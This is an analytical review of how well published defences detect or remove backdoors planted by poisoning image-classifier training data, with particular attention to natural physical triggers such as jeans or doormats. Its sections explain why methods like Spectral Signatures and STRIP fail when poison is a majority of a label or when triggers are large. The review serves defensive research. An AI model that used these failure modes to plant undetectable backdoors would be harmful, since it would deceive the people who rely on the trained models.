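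Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is small. Wang, Mei and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, add that such methods also assume a fixed pattern. A chain-link fence across the whole picture meets neither assumption. Neural Cleanse can also find a "trigger" for an unpoisoned label. In an example from *Pick your Poison* (2023), the pattern it rebuilt for the label "airplane" looked like a real aeroplane.

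### Searching for a minority among images with the same label

Activation Clustering checks a training set for poisoned images using a model trained on that set. According to *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018), a model gives a poisoned image and an ordinary image of the target class the same label for different reasons. For example, it labels an ordinary picture "horse" because of the horse, but a poisoned one because of the jeans. The values in the network's last hidden layer, called activations, should therefore differ. For each label, the method collects these activations, compresses them to fewer dimensions and sorts them into two groups with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. If one group is small and clearly separate from the other, this suggests that some images with that label are poisoned.

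As *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out, k-means produces two groups whether or not any images are poisoned, so the user has to judge whether the split indicates poisoning. Tao and colleagues used a standard score for how well the groups separate and found that many sets of clean images scored higher than sets containing backdoor images.

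Spectral Signatures uses activations too, but ranks the images instead of grouping them. For each label, it finds the direction v along which the activations vary most, and scores image i by

$$\tau_i=\big((r_i-\bar r)\cdot v\big)^2$$

where r_i is the image's activations and r̄ is the average for that label. The user removes the images with the highest scores.

Both methods work best when poisoned images are a minority of the images with the target label. Let ε be their share, and let d be the distance along v between the average clean image and the average poisoned one. Then the average clean image is εd from the overall average, and the average poisoned image is (1 − ε)d from it, so the clean one is farther away if ε is more than one half.

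The found sets can break this assumption. In the earlier example of a ten-class set with "horse" as the target, 450 of the 650 images labelled "horse" are poisoned. The average clean image is then 0.69d from the centre and the average poisoned one 0.31d, so Spectral Signatures would tend to give real horses the higher scores. If the target label isn't one of the set's own classes, every image with that label is poisoned, so there are no clean images to separate them from. The published description doesn't specify which design Wenger and colleagues used, but at an injection rate of 0.2 poisoned images are the majority of the target label in both, even with a digital trigger. With 200 clean images in each of ten classes, they are a minority only at rates below about 0.09.

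Results with digital triggers fit this explanation fairly well. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested Spectral Signatures as a baseline in *VDC*. On CIFAR-10, where about 47 percent of the images with the target label were poisoned, Spectral Signatures flagged 60 percent of the poisoned images and 49 percent of the clean ones. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, where that share was about 91 percent, it flagged 46 percent of the poisoned images and 50 percent of the clean ones.

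### Checking one image at a time

STRIP checks images while the model is in use. It blends each new image with several random clean ones and measures how much the model's answers vary. The usual measure is entropy:

$$H=-\sum_{c}p_c\log_2 p_c$$

where p_c is the probability that the model gives to class c. For ten classes, entropy ranges from 0, when the model is certain, to about 3.3, when all the classes are equally likely. A trigger that still works after blending keeps the answer at the target label, so low entropy is suspicious. The assumption is that the trigger stays recognisable under another picture. A bright square of pixels often does, but a pair of jeans probably fades into the mixture.

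SentiNet first picks out suspicious images and a likely target label, then uses GradCAM heat maps to show which regions of each image contributed most to that label. If the same object or region is highlighted across images, it may be the trigger. SentiNet works on the assumption that the trigger dominates the decision and, for its earlier steps, that the trigger is small.

### The results on six found sets

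| Defence | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Models in which it flagged the correct target label | 16% |
| Activation Clustering | Poisoned images found | 9.7 ± 10.8% |
| Spectral Signatures | Poisoned images found | 65.0 ± 4.3% |
| STRIP | Poisoned images found | 4.0 ± 4.0% |
| SentiNet (heat maps only) | Trigger images in which the heat map touched the trigger | 56.9 ± 18.5% |

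Wenger and colleagues conclude that the first four defences fail and that methods like SentiNet may be better. The low figures support the first conclusion. If each set had three models, 16 percent would be about three of the 18.

The 2022 results don't include false-alarm rates, so it is hard to tell how well the defences distinguished poisoned images from clean ones. In the 2020 face experiments, the researchers set STRIP to flag 5 percent of clean images. If they used the same setting in 2022, finding 4 percent of the poisoned images is no better than flagging images at random. Activation Clustering found 41 to 54 percent of the poisoned face images in 2020, compared with 9.7 percent of the poisoned images in 2022. It also flagged 58 to 74 percent of the clean face images, so a flagged image was less likely to be poisoned than one picked at random.

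### Finding 65 percent of the poison changed little

Spectral Signatures has the highest figure in the table. But when Wenger and colleagues removed the images it flagged and retrained the models, trigger accuracy fell by only 4 percent on average. In the 2020 face experiments, the drop was less than 2 percent.

The effect of removing images depends on how many clean ones go too. If a defence removes a share t of the poisoned images and a share f of the clean ones, the injection rate changes from ρ to

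$$\rho'=\frac{(1-t)\rho}{(1-t)\rho+(1-f)(1-\rho)}$$

Suppose a training set has a poisoning rate of 0.20 and a defence removes 65 percent of the poisoned images. The rate falls to 0.08 if the defence removes no clean images, and to about 0.15 if it removes half of them. If it also removes 65 percent of the clean images, the rate stays at 0.20. To lower the rate to 0.01 without losing any clean images, a defence would have to remove 96 percent of the poisoned ones.

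A defence that detects nearly all the poisoned images may still not prevent a backdoor. Zhu and colleagues tested several defences against digital triggers on CIFAR-10 and retrained models after using each one. In one attack, a statistical method called SCAn found 99.5 percent of the poisoned images, leaving about 24 of 4,500. The retrained model still gave the target label to 20 percent of the images with the trigger. Another method missed slightly more poisoned images in the same attack, but its retrained model gave the target label to only 1 percent of the images with the trigger. The result may therefore depend on which poisoned images remain as well as how many, although differences between training runs could also explain the gap.

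Wenger and colleagues attribute the failures to the triggers being physical. They have some evidence from faces, where physical triggers and clean images activated many of the same neurons. But the same defences also fail on digital triggers when there is enough poison. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* reports two tests on CIFAR-10 in which 5 percent of all training images carried a digital trigger and a false label. Without a defence, the models correctly labelled 11 to 13 percent of the trigger images. Removing the images that Spectral Signatures flagged raised this to 13 to 14 percent, and Activation Clustering made almost no difference.

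A researcher could test how much the physical trigger matters by running the same defences on the comparison set suggested earlier, with a yellow sticker edited into clean photographs. If the defences fail again, the cause is probably the amount of poison or the layout of the set, not the physical object.

### What SentiNet's score measures

The 56.9 percent comes from a favourable test. SentiNet's code was not public, so Wenger and colleagues used only the GradCAM part and supplied the trigger images and the target label themselves. In real use, finding these is a large part of the task. Two of the researchers then looked at the heat maps for 25 images per model and counted an image as a success if either of them thought the highlighted region touched any part of the trigger. If each inspector wrongly said yes to 10 percent of the images, independently of the other, 19 percent would be wrongly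 counted as successes.

The results vary widely between triggers:

| Collection | Trigger | Heat map touched the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Open Images | Chair | 82.6% |
| ImageNet | Doormat | 74.6% |
| ImageNet | Jeans | 57.3% |
| ImageNet | Chain-link fence | 57.3% |
| Open Images | Jeans | 41.3% |
| Open Images | Wheel | 28.0% |

A highlighted region can easily overlap a large object by chance. If a doormat fills a third of the picture, a region highlighted around the dog will often overlap the doormat too. The results lack a comparison with the same test on a model without a backdoor. If that model's heat maps for the target label overlapped chairs in 70 percent of the images, the 82.6 percent result would mean little.

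The low figures are ambiguous too. A heat map that misses the wheel may be wrong, or it may correctly show that the model responds to something else in the photograph.

### Edited and generated sets give different answers

Yang and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on models trained with images that an image model had either edited or generated from scratch, and on clean models for comparison. These are the anomaly indices:

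| Training images and trigger | Clean model | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| Edited, tennis ball | 1.52 | 1.68 |
| Edited, book | 1.57 | 1.60 |
| Generated, tennis ball | 1.06 | 4.46 |
| Generated, book | 1.31 | 2.19 |

The paper reverses the threshold, treating an index below 2 as the sign of a backdoor. The correct rule, which also fits the paper's conclusions, is that an index above 2 indicates one. By that rule, Neural Cleanse detected the backdoor in both models trained on generated images and in neither of those trained on edited ones. Testing clean models too makes this result much more informative than testing backdoored models alone. For the edited book, the backdoor raised the index by only 0.03 over the clean model.

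Yang and colleagues suggest that the generated triggers were easier to detect because they were larger. This is odd because Neural Cleanse searches for small changes. Another possible explanation is that the generated sets created stronger backdoors, so a smaller change was enough to produce the target label.

A second defence, Neural Attention Distillation, showed the opposite pattern and worked better on edited images than on generated ones. It fine-tunes a copy of the model on clean images, then trains the original to match the copy's internal attention. Trigger accuracy on the edited sets was 76 to 80 percent before the defence and fell to about 40 percent for the book and 62 percent for the tennis ball. On the generated sets, it stayed at 90 and 78 percent. The ranking of these two defences therefore depends on whether they are tested on edited or generated images. STRIP failed on all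 four sets, as did Fine Pruning, which removes neurons that are inactive on clean images.

Backdoors planted by changing only the label lists of a multi-label collection have also withstood defences like these. None of the seven methods tested reliably exposed the backdoor or removed it without a large loss of ordinary performance. Some hardly apply, because they search for a patch or a single object, while the trigger is a combination of ordinary things.

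### Defences tested on faces

Two other research groups have tested defences against triggers such as sunglasses. Both used photographs of faces, so the trigger sits in much the same place in every picture.

Raj, Pal and Arora extend the idea behind Neural Cleanse in *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (2025), which they had presented at a conference in 2021. They rebuild a rough trigger from the model, then search a collection of accessories, such as hats and sunglasses, for the real object most like it. If pasting that object onto clean faces usually produces one particular label, they treat the model as backdoored.

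The researchers planted backdoors in 50 single-trigger models by pasting accessories onto faces. The method's top five suggestions included the right kind and colour of accessory for 74 percent of these models, compared with 56 percent for a simple trial of every object. In a separate test on ten clean and ten backdoored models, the detector had a true positive rate of 0.94 but also flagged half of the clean models. At these rates, if one model in 100 had a backdoor, only about 2 percent of the flagged models would have one. Raj and colleagues suggest that the false alarms may be unintended backdoors, which is plausible but doesn't help a user decide which models to reject.

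Adithya A, Samavedam and colleagues (2025), in *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense*, try to repair a model instead of only detecting the backdoor. They average the activations of clean images in each class to get a "prototype". For class c, the direction towards the target class is

$$V_c=P_t-P_c$$

where P_t and P_c are the two prototypes. A trigger should push an image in roughly this direction. The researchers then fine-tune the model on a small clean set, with an extra loss that discourages movement along V_c.

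The method is meant for many kinds of trigger, and the researchers tested it mostly on digital ones. But one of their tests is close to a natural backdoor dataset. For this test, they used an existing collection of 5,559 photographs of 180 celebrities, chose ten people, and took the real photographs of them in sunglasses as poison. The sunglasses differ from picture to picture. For two other triggers, tattoos and masks, they added the object with a photo filter. These are the results for sunglasses:

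| Defence | Clean accuracy | Trigger accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 86% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 98% | 74% |
| I-BAU | 91% | 83% |
| Neural Attention Distillation | 70% | 40% |
| MCL | 33% | 38% |
| FT-SAM | 89% | 26% |
| Prototype Guided, target label known | 72% | 5% |
| Prototype Guided, target label unknown | 63% | 2% |

I-BAU, MCL and FT-SAM are other published repair methods. The new defence from Adithya A and colleagues nearly removes the backdoor but lowers clean accuracy by 22 points. FT-SAM lowers it by 4 points but leaves a much stronger backdoor. When Adithya A and colleagues combine the two measures into one score, their method scores only slightly higher, 0.86 to 0.83. Whether it is the better choice depends on how much damage a successful trigger could do.

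The researchers suggest finding the target label with Neural Cleanse, but it flagged the correct label in only 16 percent of the models trained on found sets. In the other models, it might still rank the correct label first without reaching the threshold, but that needs testing. The version that doesn't need the target label avoids this problem but lowers clean accuracy further.

Adithya A and colleagues also conclude that earlier defences struggle when the trigger varies, which would make found sets harder to defend, but their figures are mixed. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced trigger accuracy from 100 to 21 percent for several different masks, but only from 72 to 32 percent for a tattoo that was always the same. It worked least well on sunglasses, the only trigger in unedited photographs.

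### Asking whether the label fits the picture

The poisoned images in a found set are obviously mislabelled, such as a photograph of a guitar labelled "horse", but none of the defences so far makes use of this mismatch. Wenger and colleagues acknowledge that removing such images would be the most obvious defence, but dismiss it because people would have to find too many of them by hand.

Vision-language models can now do much of this work. *VDC*, short for Versatile Data Cleanser, was an early attempt. Zhu and colleagues built it from a language model, GPT-3.5, and InstructBLIP, a model that answers questions about images:

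1. The language model writes questions from the label alone. For "airplane", one question is whether the object in the picture is designed for flying. There are also general requests, such as to describe the image briefly.
2. InstructBLIP answers the questions by examining the picture.
3. The method compares the answers with those expected for the label. If fewer than half match, it flags the image.

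*VDC* found 99.94 percent of the poisoned images in the 100-class subset of ImageNet and wrongly flagged 1.55 percent of the clean ones, using eight questions per image. The triggers were digital, but the method doesn't search for a trigger, so it matters little whether the trigger is a pixel pattern or a physical object such as a pair of jeans.

Zhu and colleagues also tested unedited images with wrong labels, which are closer to the found sets. The method found 95 percent of the wrong labels when they were assigned at random, and 92 percent when each chosen image was moved to the next class in ImageNet's list. The second figure is probably lower because neighbouring classes in the list are often related. In a set of ten dog breeds, the method found 92 to 97 percent of the wrong labels but also flagged 8 percent of the correct ones.

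The doormat set, with its seven dog breeds, would probably be harder for such a check than a set where guitars and motorcycles carry the label "horse". Open Images photographs may also cause more false alarms than ImageNet ones, because a brief description of a street scene may not mention a small scarf even when the label is "scarf". Testing *VDC* or a newer model on the six sets would take little effort and would show how much these problems matter.

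At the 92 percent detection rate and 1.55 percent false-alarm rate, the check would miss about 38 of 500 poisoned images and wrongly remove 31 of 2,000 clean ones. The injection rate would drop from 0.20 to about 0.02. If the check worked as well as it did on images with digital triggers, it would probably remove every poisoned image.

### Are there too many images to inspect?

At five seconds per image, one person checking the found sets by eye could look through 2,500 images in three and a half hours, and would notice the poison in less than a minute. In the "horse" example, the chance that ten random images with that label all show real horses is less than 1 in 100,000.

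The objection was about much larger collections. At the same speed, one person would need about 1,800 hours, or 45 working weeks, to check all of ImageNet's training images. If that person looked only at images flagged by an automatic check, a false-alarm rate of 1.55 percent would leave about 20,000 clean images to review, which would take 28 hours. A rate of 8 percent would raise that to about 144 hours. The model would have to answer roughly 10 million questions, but running such models has become much cheaper since 2023. The 2022 assumption therefore no longer holds for collections of this size, at least when the labels are plainly false.

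For a billion images, a false-alarm rate of 1.55 percent would still leave more than 20,000 hours of checking. A company could delete every flagged image without checking it, but would then lose some unusual, correctly labelled pictures. The check also doesn't help someone who has only the finished model. As Zhu and colleagues acknowledge, it can't find poisoned images whose labels are correct, such as those in Dao and colleagues' clean-label face sets.

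For multi-label collections, the check also has to ask which objects are missing from the list.

### Why a trigger looks like any other feature

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* argues that a backdoor is indistinguishable from a natural feature unless the defender assumes something about the data. Many defences borrow from robust statistics, where the task is to find planted points among data from a known distribution. Nobody can write down that distribution for photographs. A rare pattern that strongly predicts one label might be a planted trigger or a natural feature.

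The paper supports this with an experiment in which the researchers pasted hats onto ImageNet pictures of cats and left the labels correct. The trained models then tended to label other pictures with hats as cats. An unaltered collection could also contain many cats in hats by chance. Ordinary training data can have the same effect. Models trained on CIFAR-10 are more likely to label a picture "deer" if antlers are added to it.

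The researchers sort existing defences by what they assume:

- Clean and poisoned images separate in the model's activations.
- The trigger has a certain form, such as being small.
- Poisoned images don't help the model to classify clean ones.
- The clean data has enough strong, common features for a model to do well even if it ignores rare ones.

Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures depend on the first assumption, and Neural Cleanse depends on the second. The found sets violate the second assumption and may violate the first.

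They seem to satisfy the third assumption, since adding poison lowered clean accuracy by 7 to 11 points, though accuracy rose again at higher injection rates. Defences based on this assumption are therefore good candidates for testing. One of them, Inverse Self-Paced Learning, did well in the paper's four tests with false labels and digital triggers. Models retrained after this defence was applied labelled 85 to 86 percent of the trigger images correctly, almost the same as for clean images.

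The paper also proposes a fifth assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. If g(k) is how well a model does on images with a feature after training on k other examples of it, the feature's strength is

$$s(k)=g(k+1)-g(k)$$

A feature is strong if one extra example of it makes a large difference. To estimate feature strength in CIFAR-10, the researchers trained 100,000 small models on random parts of the training set. They then removed the images that seemed to share the strongest feature and retrained. In all eight tests, the new models labelled 83 to 85 percent of the trigger images correctly.

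In one of those tests, the method failed at first because the set contained so much poison that adding one more poisoned example made no difference. Using smaller random subsets solved the problem. Found sets also contain a lot of poison, and their triggers are weaker. Jeans and doormats have a trigger accuracy of 58 to 68 percent, so they may not be the strongest feature in the set.

The argument applies directly to found sets because their triggers are natural features. If the labels were only numbers, class 7 would contain pictures of horses and pictures of various things with jeans. A "sports equipment" class might similarly contain balls and rackets, and nobody could tell from the pictures and numbers that only the first class is poisoned.

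A label check can tell them apart because it uses outside knowledge of what "horse" means. It assumes that a correct label describes something visible in the picture, so it is not a counterexample to the argument. That assumption is good for the found sets but doesn't help with the cats in hats, where every label is true.

### Designing a fair test

The first step is to decide what the defender is given. Most found sets are an easy test for a defence that receives the training images and class names, because it can use a label check. The test is much harder when the defence receives only a model, or labels without names. Comparing defences across these settings without stating the difference would be misleading.

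Researchers should report every detection rate with the false-alarm rate measured at the same threshold. They should set that threshold before the test, using triggers that are not in it. Measuring the false-alarm rate of a defence that classifies whole models requires a fair number of clean models. If the defence flags none of ten clean models, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence. With 60 clean models and no false alarms, the upper limit is about 5 percent.

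The clean models should have the same design and starting network as the backdoored ones, and train on the same photographs with their true labels. Defences that examine training images should also be run on this correctly labelled version of the set. If a defence flags jeans there too, it has found a natural feature of the photographs. The researcher has to decide in advance whether this counts as a false alarm, because a strong natural trigger may be worth knowing about.

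The number of triggers matters more than the number of images. SentiNet's average of 56.9 percent comes from six triggers. If they were a random sample of possible triggers, the 95 percent confidence interval for the average would run from about 36 to 78 percent, and testing more images per trigger would hardly narrow it. A good test would include large and small triggers, objects that vary and objects that look alike, and several target labels for each, with separate results for every trigger. It should also include a digital trigger for comparison and at least one injection rate low enough that poisoned images are a minority of the images with the target label.

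If a defence removes images, the researcher should retrain the model from the same starting network and report both clean and trigger accuracy. They should repeat this several times, because a few remaining poisoned images can make a large difference. They should also keep the number of training updates the same, since a smaller set otherwise means less training. As a control, they can remove the same number of images at random and retrain. If Spectral Signatures lowers trigger accuracy by 4 percent and random removal lowers it by 3, the defence has contributed almost nothing.
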